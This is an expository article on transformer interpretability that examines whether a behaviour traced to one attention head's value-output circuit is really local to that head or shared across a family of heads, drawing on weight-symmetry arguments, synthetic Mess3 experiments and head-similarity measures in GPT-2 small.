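# Whether an attention head's value-output circuit is local to the head or shared by a family of heads

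## What an attention head reads and writes

The transformer is the neural-network design behind almost all current large language models. Its attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position in a text to another. A small transformer has about a hundred heads, and a large one has thousands. Each head has two circuits. The query-key (QK) circuit sets how much each position draws from each earlier one. The value-output (OV) circuit determines what information the head carries, given those proportions.

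Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity, and they often attribute a behaviour to the value-output (OV) circuit of one head. But heads add their outputs together, and several may push the model the same way. One head's OV weights then give only part of the explanation, and that part sometimes makes little sense alone. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) supplied most of the vocabulary for this problem, using models with at most two layers.

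### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on every position separately. Heads and MLPs both compute something from the current vector and add the result to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

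The stream itself does no processing, so whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component adds its negative. The 768 coordinates have no individual meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get exactly the same model. A direction in the stream gets its meaning only from the weights that write to it and read from it.

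Layer normalisation complicates this description because it rescales the vector before each read. Elhage and colleagues fold most of it into the neighbouring weights, leaving one scaling factor per position that varies with the text. The standard formulas for a head omit this factor and the constant bias terms.

### One head, step by step

Let x_j be the stream vector at position j, and consider what one head adds at position i.

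The head first computes its attention pattern. A query matrix W_Q turns x_i into a short vector called the query, and a key matrix W_K turns each x_j into a short vector called the key. In GPT-2 small, both vectors have 64 entries. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of 64, gives a score for each position up to and including i. Softmax then converts the scores into positive weights A_ij that sum to one. A head "attends to" position j when A_ij is large.

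Next, the value matrix W_V compresses each source vector into a value vector, again of 64 numbers. The head averages the value vectors using the attention weights. Finally the output matrix W_O expands the average back to 768 numbers, and the model adds the result to the stream at position i:

```
v_j = W_V x_j              (value at each source)
r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j         (attention-weighted mix)
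h_i = W_O r_i              (what the head writes at i)
```

The weights A_ij are ordinary numbers, so W_O can move inside the sum:

```
h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j
```

The matrix W_OV = W_O W_V is the OV circuit. When vectors are treated as rows, as in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando et al., 2024), the same map is written W_V W_O. Grouping the query and key matrices in the same way gives the QK circuit, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which determines the attention pattern.

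Model code usually hides the separateness of the heads. It stacks the mixed value vectors of all heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Cutting the large matrix into blocks, one per head, shows that the product is just a sum:

```
attention layer's output at i = Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h x_j
```

The OV part of a head is linear, but the head as a whole is not, because its attention pattern depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which you run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns fixed. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

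The separation also limits what one head can do. Once a position attends to a source, the content it receives depends on the source alone, and the destination affects only the strength. Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this in their one-layer models. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Two heads with different patterns could avoid this, with one attending to "keep" from "in" and the other from "at". So a layer can perform some computations with two heads that it can't with one.

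### A narrow channel

Everything a head moves passes through its 64-number value vector, so the 768 × 768 matrix W_OV has rank at most 64, as the table of GPT-2's weight shapes in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows. The full matrix has 589,824 entries, but its two factors contain only 98,304 numbers in total.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) states that a head can therefore read from and write to only a small subspace of the stream. The read subspace consists of the 64 dimensions that affect W_V's output, so two source vectors that differ only in the other 704 produce identical value vectors. The write subspace consists of the 64 dimensions that W_O can produce, and it need not be the same as the read subspace.

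Elhage and colleagues note that, with subspaces this small, heads can easily write to disjoint ones. In GPT-2 small, the twelve heads in a layer have 64 write dimensions each, which together equal the residual stream's 768 dimensions. But the model's 144 heads have 9,216 write dimensions in total, so their write subspaces cannot all be independent. These counts limit where heads can write, but what they write on a given text also depends on their attention patterns and the contents of the source positions.

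### Only the product counts

It is tempting to study W_V and W_O separately, taking the first as what the head reads and the second as what it writes. The individual entries of these matrices will not bear that. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, replace W_V with M⁻¹ W_V, and replace W_O with W_O M. The product is unchanged:

```
(W_O M)(M⁻¹ W_V) = W_O W_V
```

Both matrices now contain different numbers, but the head does exactly what it did before. Its read and write subspaces stay the same because M only picks a new basis for the 64-number channel between them. M can change the magnitude of either matrix and the meaning of any single coordinate of the value vector.

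*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that a measurement can go badly wrong if it ignores this freedom. The simplest case is to multiply W_V by a constant and divide W_O by the same constant, and queries and keys can be rescaled in a similar way. Some pruning methods rank heads by the size of the training gradient on their weights. Kim proved that, if the gradients are not zero, suitable constants can produce any ranking without changing the model's function. In one test, Kim took two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions and used such a ranking to remove 22 heads from each. The two lists of removed heads differed in four places, and one pruned model scored 94.84% while the other scored 50.92%, about what guessing would get. The public models Kim examined were only mildly unbalanced (constants between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance them),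 but even the smallest rescalings in the study changed rankings.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of key and value weights. For this case, *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) applies a single change of basis M to the shared value matrix and to the output block of every head in the group. Heads in such a group read from the same subspace by design, so this overlap is not evidence that training made them similar. Their attention patterns and output blocks can still differ.

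A model with a spare head could also split one head's function across two heads without changing any output. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, take the QK and OV products as the canonical description of a head, and observe that one head is exactly equivalent to two with the same QK circuit and OV matrices αW_OV and (1 − α)W_OV. The number of heads that contribute to a behaviour therefore depends on the particular weights and cannot be determined from the model's outputs alone.

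### From a write to a token score

A vector of 768 numbers tells a reader nothing directly. The usual way to interpret it is through the logits. The final stream is a sum of the token embedding, every head's output and every MLP's output, and W_U acts on that sum linearly, so each component has its own additive share of every logit. Researchers call this share direct logit attribution. Let u_t be the row of W_U that belongs to token t. The share of a head writing at the last position i is

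```
u_t · h_i = Σ_j A_ij (u_t · W_OV x_j)
```

and the right-hand side divides it further by source position.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Researchers therefore prefer to measure the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens. Suppose a prompt could continue with "Paris" or "Rome", and a head adds 2.0 to the first logit and 1.5 to the second. The head adds 0.5 to the difference, which multiplies the odds of "Paris" over "Rome" by e^0.5, about 1.65. The vector u_Paris − u_Rome, scaled to length one, is an example of a write direction, meaning a direction in the stream along which researchers can measure a behaviour and find which heads contribute to it.

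When a behaviour has no convenient pair of tokens, a feature from a sparse autoencoder can serve as the write direction. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more features than the vector has dimensions, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

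Direct logit attribution measures only the direct path from a head to the output. A head may write something that has little direct effect on the logits but that a later MLP turns into the answer. Detecting such indirect effects requires an intervention.

In ablation, a cruder intervention than activation patching, the researcher deletes a head's output or replaces it with its average over many texts, then records how the prediction changes. Activation patching replaces the output with the one the same head produced on a different text. If the original prompt calls for "Italy" and the other for "France", and the patch changes the answer to "France", the patched output carried information that distinguishes the two. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, use "ablation" only for outright removal, while Ferrando and colleagues describe zeroing, averaging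 and swapping as variants of one operation. The choice of replacement matters because setting an output to zero can put the model in a state that no real text would produce.

A patch can also be confined to one direction. For a unit vector u, with h the head's output on the original text and h* its output on the other, the patched output is

```
h − (u · h) u + (u · h*) u
```

which swaps the part along u and leaves the rest alone.

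After either intervention, the later layers receive an altered stream, which may change their outputs. The total effect is the change in the prediction, including the effect of those later changes. Path patching isolates the direct effect by holding the later components at their original values. The total and direct effects can differ widely, partly because later components sometimes make up for what an ablation removed (self-repair).

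### Heads in series and heads in parallel

Heads can work together in two ways. One is in series, where a later head reads what an earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The earlier head's output can enter the later head's queries, keys or values.

In Elhage and colleagues' best-known example, a second-layer head's keys depend on what a first-layer head wrote. Suppose "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" now appears again. The first-layer head has already recorded, at the position of "Potter", that the preceding token was "Harry". The second-layer head's query from the new "Harry" matches the key built from that record, so the head attends to "Potter" and raises that token's score through its OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues named the second-layer head an induction head. They first reported that the induction heads in one two-layer model relied on a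 single earlier head. After correcting a software bug, they found that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

When heads compose through their values, their OV circuits form a chain. If head 2 moves what head 1 moved, the pair acts like one extra head. Its OV matrix is W_OV² W_OV¹, where the superscripts number the heads, and its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. Elhage and colleagues measure how strongly two heads compose in this way by dividing the norm of the product matrix by the norms of its factors. In the same two-layer model, ablating all such chains at once had little effect on the loss, though they suspected that chains matter more in larger models.

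When two heads work in parallel, neither depends on the other's output. Both write to the residual stream, and their contributions along a given direction add up. If three heads contribute 1.2, 0.9 and −0.6 to the difference between "Paris" and "Rome", the unembedding receives 1.5, just as it would from a single head contributing 1.5. Parallel heads can be in different layers, as long as they all write before whatever reads the total. The question of whether OV circuits are local or shared concerns heads that work in parallel.

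Elhage and colleagues mention only in passing that several heads might share a value-output (OV) circuit, but they give two reasons to expect it. A value vector limits how much information a head can carry, and a model sometimes devotes an additional head to the same attention pattern to carry more. They also warn that one head may give a token zero weight because another head attends to that token and performs the same role. In their one-layer model, ten of the twelve heads were copying heads by a summary measure based on the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own score on average. They acknowledge that the measure is rough, and it does not show whether the ten heads copy the same tokens in the same contexts or divide the vocabulary among them.

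## What "local" and "shared" can mean

Every OV circuit is local in the sense that each OV matrix belongs to one head, but this is true by definition and explains nothing about the model's behaviour. A researcher who attributes a behaviour to one head's OV circuit is making a stronger claim, that you can predict what the attention layers write for that behaviour from this head's attention pattern and OV weights, without knowing anything about the other heads. That claim can be false in more than one way.

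The claim also has to be about a particular behaviour, because one head can do several unrelated things. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) broke heads and MLPs in language models into singular directions, which are independent pairs of one direction the component reads and one it writes, and found separate computations superposed within a single head. A head might therefore fully explain one behaviour and play only a minor part in another. So locality is a property of a behaviour, measured along a write direction u on a stated set of texts, rather than of a head in general.

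### Four claims about one direction

Take a unit vector u and the output h_i of head h at position i. The head's contribution along u is

```
c_h = u · h_i = Σ_j A^h_ij (u · W_OV^h x_j) = Σ_j A^h_ij (r_h · x_j)

where  r_h = (W_OV^h)ᵀ u
```

The vector r_h is the head's effective read vector, the direction it reads from a source position when it writes along u. In GPT-2 small, this step replaces a 768 × 768 matrix with 768 numbers. It loses no information about what the head writes along u, since the rest of the matrix only affects directions perpendicular to u. A change of basis inside the head doesn't change r_h.

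Let C be the sum of c_h over all heads. Four different claims about C then become possible:

- The behaviour is head-local if one head k does nearly all the writing, meaning that the sum of |c_h| over the other heads is small next to |c_k|. The absolute values matter here. Without them, two other heads contributing +3 and −3 would count as nothing.
- The heads form a duplicate family if several of them contribute substantially and their read vectors point the same way, so that r_h ≈ α_h r with every α_h positive. The total is then Σ_j (Σ_h α_h A^h_ij)(r · x_j), which describes one reader with a pooled attention pattern.
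- They form a complementary family if their read vectors differ and each has a description that makes sense alone. One head might respond to the names of countries and another to the language of the text.
- They form a collective family if the separate terms have no such description but the sum does.

After choosing thresholds for "nearly all" and "nearly parallel", a researcher can identify head-local behaviour and duplicate families by arithmetic. Telling a complementary family from a collective one requires judgement about what counts as a description. A researcher who finds no sensible description of a head may have missed one, so any claim that a family is collective is somewhat provisional.

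Read vectors are also easiest to compare within a layer. If a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 9 have parallel read vectors, they detect the same direction, but the five layers between them have added to the residual stream, so the model may store something different along that direction by layer 9.

### Three heads that add up to one

Suppose u is the direction from "Rome" to "Paris", and three heads in one layer all attend fully to the same source position. The vector there contains three perpendicular features of length one: a for a mention of France, b for text in French, and d for a Paris landmark. Each is present with strength 1, so the relevant part of the source vector is x = a + b + d. The table gives four sets of read vectors, and in each set the contributions sum to 1.

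| Claim | Read vectors | Contributions | Effective number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-local | 0.9a; 0.05a; 0.05a | 0.9; 0.05; 0.05 | 1.2 |
| Duplicate family | 0.4a; 0.3a; 0.3a | 0.4; 0.3; 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Complementary family | 0.4a; 0.3b; 0.3d | 0.4; 0.3; 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Collective family | 0.5a + 1.5b; 0.5a − 2b; 0.5b | 2.0; −1.5; 0.5 | 2.5 |

The last column comes from the formula

```
effective number = (Σ_h |c_h|)² / Σ_h c_h²
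```

which equals 1 when one head does everything and n when n heads contribute equal amounts. For the collective family it is 4² / (4 + 2.25 + 0.25) = 16 / 6.5, or about 2.5. Economists use the same form to count the effective number of firms in a market. Here it is only an illustration, since interpretability research has no established index of this kind.

The index cannot distinguish duplicates from complements. Both score 2.9 because the formula uses only the sizes of the contributions. Changing the text reveals the difference. If the source no longer mentions France, a disappears and x = b + d. The duplicates then contribute nothing, while the complementary heads still contribute a total of 0.6.

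In the collective family, the three read vectors sum to exactly a because the b terms cancel, so together the heads detect only mentions of France. But b dominates each head taken separately. If the French-language feature doubles in strength, the contributions become 3.5, −3.5 and 1.0, and the total is still 1. Someone studying the first head alone would correctly conclude that it detects French text, but would be wrong to explain the heads' combined behaviour that way.

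But a family can include a head with a negative contribution without being collective. Read vectors of 2a, −1.5b and 0.5d would give the same three numbers on the original text, and each head would have a clear role, with the second suppressing "Paris" when the text is in French. We can't distinguish these possibilities from the contributions on one text.

A deeper problem with counting heads is that the count can change even when the model's outputs don't. If we split the main head in the head-local case into two halves with the same attention pattern, which Theus and colleagues showed is possible, the contributions become 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and the effective number of heads rises from 1.2 to 2.4.

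### Moving weights from one head to another

Splitting a head is a special case of a wider freedom. Suppose two heads in the same layer have the same attention pattern A_ij on every text, and write W¹ and W² for their OV matrices. Their joint output is

```
Σ_j A_ij W¹ x_j + Σ_j A_ij W² x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W¹ + W²) x_j
```

Only the sum of the matrices affects anything downstream. So one can add a matrix N to W¹, subtract it from W², and get the same output:

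```
(W¹ + N) + (W² − N) = W¹ + W²
```

Along u, this adds n = Nᵀu to the read vector of head 1 and subtracts it from that of head 2, without changing the function the model computes. For the duplicates in the table, the first two read vectors are 0.4a and 0.3a. With n = 0.3a, they become 0.7a and 0. If the third head's share is moved to head 1 in the same way, head 1 produces all of the behaviour, which is then head-local. With n = 5b instead, the first two read vectors become 0.4a + 5b and 0.3a − 5b, and the heads form a collective family with large cancellation.

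N must leave each head's matrix with a rank of at most 64. If N writes only along u, it meets this limit whenever each of the two heads can already write along u or read n. Moving 0.3a between heads that both read a always satisfies this condition.

The division is most constrained when W¹ + W² has rank 128, the maximum for two heads. Even then, there are many ways to divide the sum into two matrices of rank 64. Counting free parameters gives a continuous family of 2 × 64 × 64 = 8,192 dimensions. For any direction u that the pair writes to, some of these divisions give the whole read vector to head 1 and others give it to head 2. The rank limit does rule out exact duplication here, because a sum of rank 128 requires the two read subspaces to have no direction in common, so two non-zero read vectors can't be parallel.

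Grouped-query models allow more exchanges between heads. Two query heads that share a value matrix W_V can exchange a term N = P W_V for any P of the right shape, because each resulting OV matrix still factors through W_V.

The patterns need not be equal either. It is enough that they are linearly dependent, meaning that some numbers β_h, not all zero, satisfy

```
Σ_h β_h A^h_ij = 0   for all i and j, on every text
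```

Suppose the attention patterns A_h of the heads in a layer always satisfy Σ_h β_h A_h = 0, where the coefficients β_h are not all zero. These coefficients must sum to zero because each head's attention weights sum to one. Adding β_h N to each head's OV matrix, for some fixed matrix N, then leaves the layer's output unchanged because the added terms cancel. For example, if head 3 always attends with the average of the patterns of heads 1 and 2, one can delete head 3 and add half of its OV matrix to each of theirs, provided the new matrices stay within the maximum rank for a head.

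Two trained heads rarely have exactly equal patterns on all texts. When the patterns are only close, moving N changes the output by Σ_j (A¹_ij − A²_ij) N x_j, which is small if the patterns nearly agree or N is small. But researchers usually study a behaviour on a narrow set of prompts, where near-equality is much more common. If two heads both put almost all their attention on the same name in every prompt, the outputs on those prompts constrain only the sum of their OV matrices, however differently the two heads behave elsewhere.

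The exchange is also exact only between heads in the same layer. Heads in different layers read different versions of the residual stream, and moving weights between them would change the input to the layers in between.

Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Heads in the same layer add their outputs.
2. On the texts that define the behaviour, some of the heads have equal or linearly dependent attention patterns.
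3. A non-zero N can move between those heads without taking any OV matrix above rank 64.
4. The models before and after the move therefore give identical outputs on those texts.
5. The two models can nonetheless differ in which of the four claims is true of them.

A model's outputs alone therefore can't establish whether the behaviour is head-local. Measurements of the residual stream after the layer can't either, because the exchange preserves those too.

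This does not show that locality is meaningless. A trained model has a particular W¹ and W², which anyone with the weights can inspect. Unlike a change of basis inside a head, an exchange alters what each head writes, so it changes the effect of removing one. In the example of the duplicates, deleting the second head lowers the total from 1 to 0.7 in the original model. If the second head's share had already moved to the first, the total stays at 1. In the version with n = 5b, the total rises to 5.7 because the second head was cancelling most of the first head's output.

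The argument also leaves room for some extra principle that selects one split over the others. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability researchers described a candidate in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal. It is a penalty on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values:

```
[ L_nuc(W_QK) · L_nuc(W_OV) ]^β,   with 1/2 < β < 1
```

The penalty was designed partly to separate skip-trigrams, which are rules such as "keep … in" being followed by "mind". If a model implements a set of independent skip-trigrams, the penalty encourages a separate head for each, with rank-one QK and OV circuits.

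Suppose two heads have the same QK circuit and OV matrices αW and (1 − α)W, with α between 0 and 1. Their combined penalty is proportional to α^β + (1 − α)^β. With β = 0.75, this is lowest when one head has all of W, and an even split raises it by about 19%. At β = 1 the sum is 1 for every such α, so the penalty would still discourage large cancelling terms like 5b but would no longer distinguish an even split from an uneven one. A criterion like this can make the choice of heads unique, but the answer then depends partly on the criterion, so a researcher who uses one has to justify it.

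### When the right computation is known in advance

When a model is trained on natural language, nobody can check a proposed division of labour between its heads against the correct one. If a head looks uninterpretable, it may be doing several jobs or part of a larger one, or the researcher may have divided the model into the wrong parts. One way around this is to train small transformers on artificial sequences whose best possible predictor has an exact formula.

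Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, did this with Mess3, a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Mess3 has three states and three symbols, and each state emits one symbol more often than the others. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and stays where it is with probability 1 − 2x.

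An ideal observer, seeing only the symbols, would keep a probability for each hidden state. The three probabilities sum to one, so this belief is a point in a triangle and varies in two dimensions. Ideal updating is recursive, since each belief depends on the previous one. A single attention layer processes all positions in parallel and can't do that. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore derived a constrained version that fits attention, which starts from the long-run probabilities π and adds a separate correction for every symbol so far:

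```
belief at position d = π + Σ_s [ P(state at d | symbol at s) − π ]
```

Each step of distance multiplies a correction by λ = 1 − 3x, an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. So the theory predicts that attention to a symbol n positions back is proportional to λⁿ. It also predicts that the OV circuit turns each symbol into a push towards one corner of the triangle. In a trained one-layer model with x = 0.15, attention fell off roughly as 0.55ⁿ, almost regardless of which symbols appeared, and the OV outputs clustered in three directions pointing to the corners.

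If x is above one third, λ is negative. The process then leaves its state so readily that evidence for a state now is evidence against it at the next step, and the corrections alternate in sign with distance. One head can't produce these alternating signs because attention weights can't be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that single-head models learned an incomplete version of the belief triangle and predicted worse. With a second head, the model reached the predicted solution. One head attended to symbols at even distances and pushed towards the matching corner, while the other attended to those at odd distances and pushed the opposite way.

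This is a clear case of a collective family. Each head's pattern skips every other position, and only the sum of the heads is a belief update. Their patterns don't overlap, so the exchange argument can't be used to merge them. The example also limits what that argument shows, because outputs can sometimes show that no single head could have done the whole computation, even though they can't show how the computation is divided.

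The question is harder when several processes run at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes in parallel, three Mess3 and two of a kind called Bloch Walk. At each step, the five outputs combine into one token from a vocabulary of 433, including a start marker. The model receives only the token's number, with nothing to indicate that five processes produced it.

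Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional latent state, and there are two natural ways to represent them all. A joint representation covers every combination of states and needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. A factored one tracks each process separately and needs only 5 × 2 = 10. Shai and colleagues measured how many dimensions explained 95% of the variance in the residual stream. The number fell from about 100 before training to 11 at the end, while a joint representation would need 135 to reach the same threshold. Their main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, which could have forced a more compact representation, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

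The five subspaces were also nearly perpendicular. The factors needed 14 dimensions in total when measured separately and 12 when measured together, so they overlapped slightly. Shai and colleagues then replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. This created correlations between the factors that a factored representation can't capture, so a model that used one lost some accuracy. The models' representations still compressed to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. They later expanded again when the fraction was large, but stayed factored when it was small.

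*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests whether separate subspaces, like the five here, have separate heads to serve them. It uses factored processes of the same general type, in which each factor requires its own independent update in its own perpendicular subspace. The paper reports that the attention circuits need not divide along the same lines, because the correct update for a factor constrains only the total that all heads deliver to its subspace. Some heads specialise in one factor, some combine with others to implement one factor, and some contribute to several factors. The arrangement depends on the generator's spectrum (the eigenvalues that set how fast evidence fades), the number of heads available and the course of training.

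Factors can share a head and still be represented in perpendicular planes. Suppose there are two Mess3 factors, A and B, both with λ = 0.7. They need the same attention pattern, so one head can serve both. Its OV matrix copies A's evidence into one plane and B's into a perpendicular plane, which uses four of the head's dimensions.

If A has λ = 0.7 and B has λ = 0.3, a single pattern can't follow both curves and the layer needs two heads. The obvious arrangement is one head per factor. But another arrangement gives the same result:

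```
distance back                      1       2       3
head 1 pattern: 0.7ⁿ               0.70    0.49    0.343
head 2 pattern: (0.7ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ)/2    0.50    0.29    0.185

A receives: head 1                 0.70    0.49    0.343
B receives: 2 × head 2 − head 1    0.30    0.09    0.027
```

Head 1 now writes to both planes, with a negative sign in B's. Head 2 writes only to B, but its attention pattern follows neither decay rate, so a researcher inspecting it would find no matching factor. The patterns are unnormalised, but the OV weights can absorb the scale, and attention to the current position can take up the remaining attention weight. This freedom is wider than the exchange of N between heads with dependent patterns, because the patterns change too, and the OV matrices compensate.

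To recover the intended computation, *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces a measure called effective subspace attention. It combines attention patterns with OV routing into a scalar for the contribution that reaches a given subspace. In the notation used above, a quantity of this kind for one direction u is

```
Σ_h A^h_ij (r_h · x_j)
```

which is the total push along u from source position j, added up over heads. An exchange of N leaves it unchanged, and so does switching between the two arrangements for A and B. In the example it would fall off as 0.3ⁿ in B's plane under either arrangement. The price is that the sum contains no information about which head did what. It can confirm that a layer carries out a predicted computation, and a researcher who wants to know whether the behaviour is head-local still has to look at the separate terms.

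Simplex, the research group of several of the researchers behind the two earlier papers, had publicly predicted how many heads such models would need. The prediction covers two independent Mess3 processes in four combinations:

| Decay rates | Predicted heads | Predicted arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | One head serves both processes |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | One head per process |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | One head for 0.7, two for −0.3 |
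| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | One head shared, the other for odd distances of the −0.7 process |

The abstract of *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* gives no head counts for these combinations, and Simplex's post contains only the forecast, so neither establishes whether the clean separation at 0.7 and 0.3 appeared. The general finding is evidence against treating that separation as a rule. Two heads are necessary at those values, but the calculation shows that the task does not require one head per process.

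The forecast that rates of 0.7 and −0.3 will need three heads looks doubtful on similar grounds. A pattern proportional to 0.7ⁿ + (−0.3)ⁿ is positive at every distance n, and its first three values are 0.40, 0.58 and 0.316. Subtracting a head with pattern 0.7ⁿ leaves (−0.3)ⁿ, the alternating curve required for the other process. So two heads could be enough in principle, if training finds that solution. Mess3 as Piotrowski and colleagues define it can't produce a rate of −0.7, because x can't exceed one half and λ therefore can't fall below −0.5. Rates of 0.4 and −0.4 would test the same idea.

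These models are all much smaller than language models and trained on less varied data, and Piotrowski and colleagues note that the details of their match no longer hold when the first layer has many heads. Some evidence suggests that shared computation is common in language models too. In the four-layer language model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes, attention-layer components typically span several heads.

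The arrangement can also change during training. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences in which several earlier positions influence the next token, some more strongly than others. At first the heads competed and converged on the most predictive pattern. Later they specialised in different patterns. The exchange argument applies most fully in the early stage, when the patterns nearly coincide and it is hard to tell from the model's outputs how the work is divided among the heads. By the end of training, the heads' patterns may differ enough that moving weights between them would change the model's predictions.

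## Comparing heads by their weights

To find out how a layer divides a behaviour among its heads, a researcher has to examine the heads separately, and starting with the weights takes the least compute. The researcher can analyse them without running the model, so the results don't depend on a choice of prompts. The weights show which directions a head can read, which it can write, and how strongly it connects one to the other, but not where the head attends on a given text or what it reads there. Two heads with identical OV matrices may never attend to the same thing, and a head that can write along u may rarely do so.

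A sound measure must also give the same answer after a change of basis inside a head. Some common similarity measures fail this test.

### Three measures of overlap

The oldest is Elhage and colleagues' measure for heads in series, now called the Composition Score. For an earlier head with OV matrix W and a later head with OV matrix W′, it is

```
CS(W′, W) = ‖W′ W‖ / (‖W′‖ ‖W‖)
```

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads the directions along which the earlier head writes most strongly. For heads in parallel, replacing W′ with its transpose compares what one head writes with what the other writes.

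The score gives most weight to each head's strongest directions. Suppose one head writes along two perpendicular directions with strengths 10 and 1, another reads along two with the same strengths, and the heads share one direction. The score is 100/101, or 0.99, if the shared direction is the strong one for both heads, and 1/101, or 0.01, if it is the weak one for both.

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue that this emphasis hides the overall overlap between two heads. They also find that the score is sensitive to the size of the matrices, even though it is divided by their norms. In GPT-2 small, the norms of the OV matrices grow with depth, and the score between OV matrices tends to fall as those norms rise (rank correlation −0.386).

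Their alternative, the Projection Kernel, discards strength and compares only subspaces. Take the write subspaces of two heads. Find the unit vector in each that makes the smallest angle with a unit vector in the other, and record the cosine of that angle. Then repeat the search among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until all 64 dimensions are used up. These are the principal angles θ_1 to θ_64, and the kernel is

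```
PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i = trace(P P′)
```

where P and P′ are the matrices that project onto the two subspaces. It runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. If two subspaces have k directions in common and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals k. In the example with strengths 10 and 1, it is 1 in both cases.

Both measures stay the same under a change of basis inside a head, since the Composition Score depends only on the product W_OV and the Projection Kernel only on the subspace. But the Projection Kernel treats a direction the head barely uses the same as its strongest one. It also doesn't measure how the head connects its read directions to its write directions.

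Neither measure takes account of the data. The Composition Score treats all input directions as equally likely, but real residual-stream vectors vary much more along some directions than others. A data-weighted similarity corrects for this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares heads with a measure of this kind. A simple form for two read subspaces starts from Σ, the average of x xᵀ over source vectors x in a set of texts:

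```
S = P Σ P
similarity = trace(S S′) / (‖S‖ ‖S′‖)
```

If the data varied equally in every direction, this would be the Projection Kernel divided by 64. For the write side, one can replace S with the average of h hᵀ over the head's actual outputs h. The result then depends on the texts, and a few directions with very large variance can dominate it. It also doesn't depend on timing or sign, so two heads that write along u on different texts, or that write in opposite directions, can score as highly as two that act together.

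### The Projection Kernel in GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested their measure against the known roles of heads in the indirect object identification task. A typical prompt is "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave a bag to", which the model should continue with "Anna". They sorted 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads into seven classes, mostly following an earlier study of the task. The classes include induction heads, name movers and backup name movers. Name movers copy the right name to the output, and backup name movers take over when a researcher removes the name movers.

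In the first test, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by overlap and checked how many of the top pairs contained labelled heads. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is 1 when every labelled head comes before every unlabelled one. The Projection Kernel averaged 0.395 and the Composition Score 0.265. A random ranking would score about 0.25, since a quarter of the heads have labels. The two measures agree fairly well over all pairs but hardly at all among the highest-scoring ones, which a researcher would look at first.

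The second test directly addresses heads in parallel. It compares weights of the same type in two heads (queries with queries, outputs with outputs) to see whether heads in the same class overlap more than other pairs. The table gives the Projection Kernel's ROC-AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random same-class pair above a random other pair (0.5 for guessing).

| Weights compared | Mean of seven classes | Induction heads | Name movers | Backup name movers |
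|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.922 |
| Keys | 0.851 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.926 |
| Values | 0.774 | 0.709 | 0.821 | 0.753 |
| Outputs | 0.753 | 0.842 | 0.712 | 0.332 |

Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that heads in the same class have large overlaps and handle similar information. The evidence is better for the QK circuit than for the OV circuit. The labels may explain part of this difference, since researchers identify induction heads by their attention patterns, which depend on queries and keys. The labels are a weaker explanation for the backup name movers, whose role is to write a name. The write subspaces of a pair of backup name movers overlap less than those of another pair about two times in three. This may be partly because all eight backup name movers are in the last three layers, and output overlap between heads in the same layer generally falls with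 depth.

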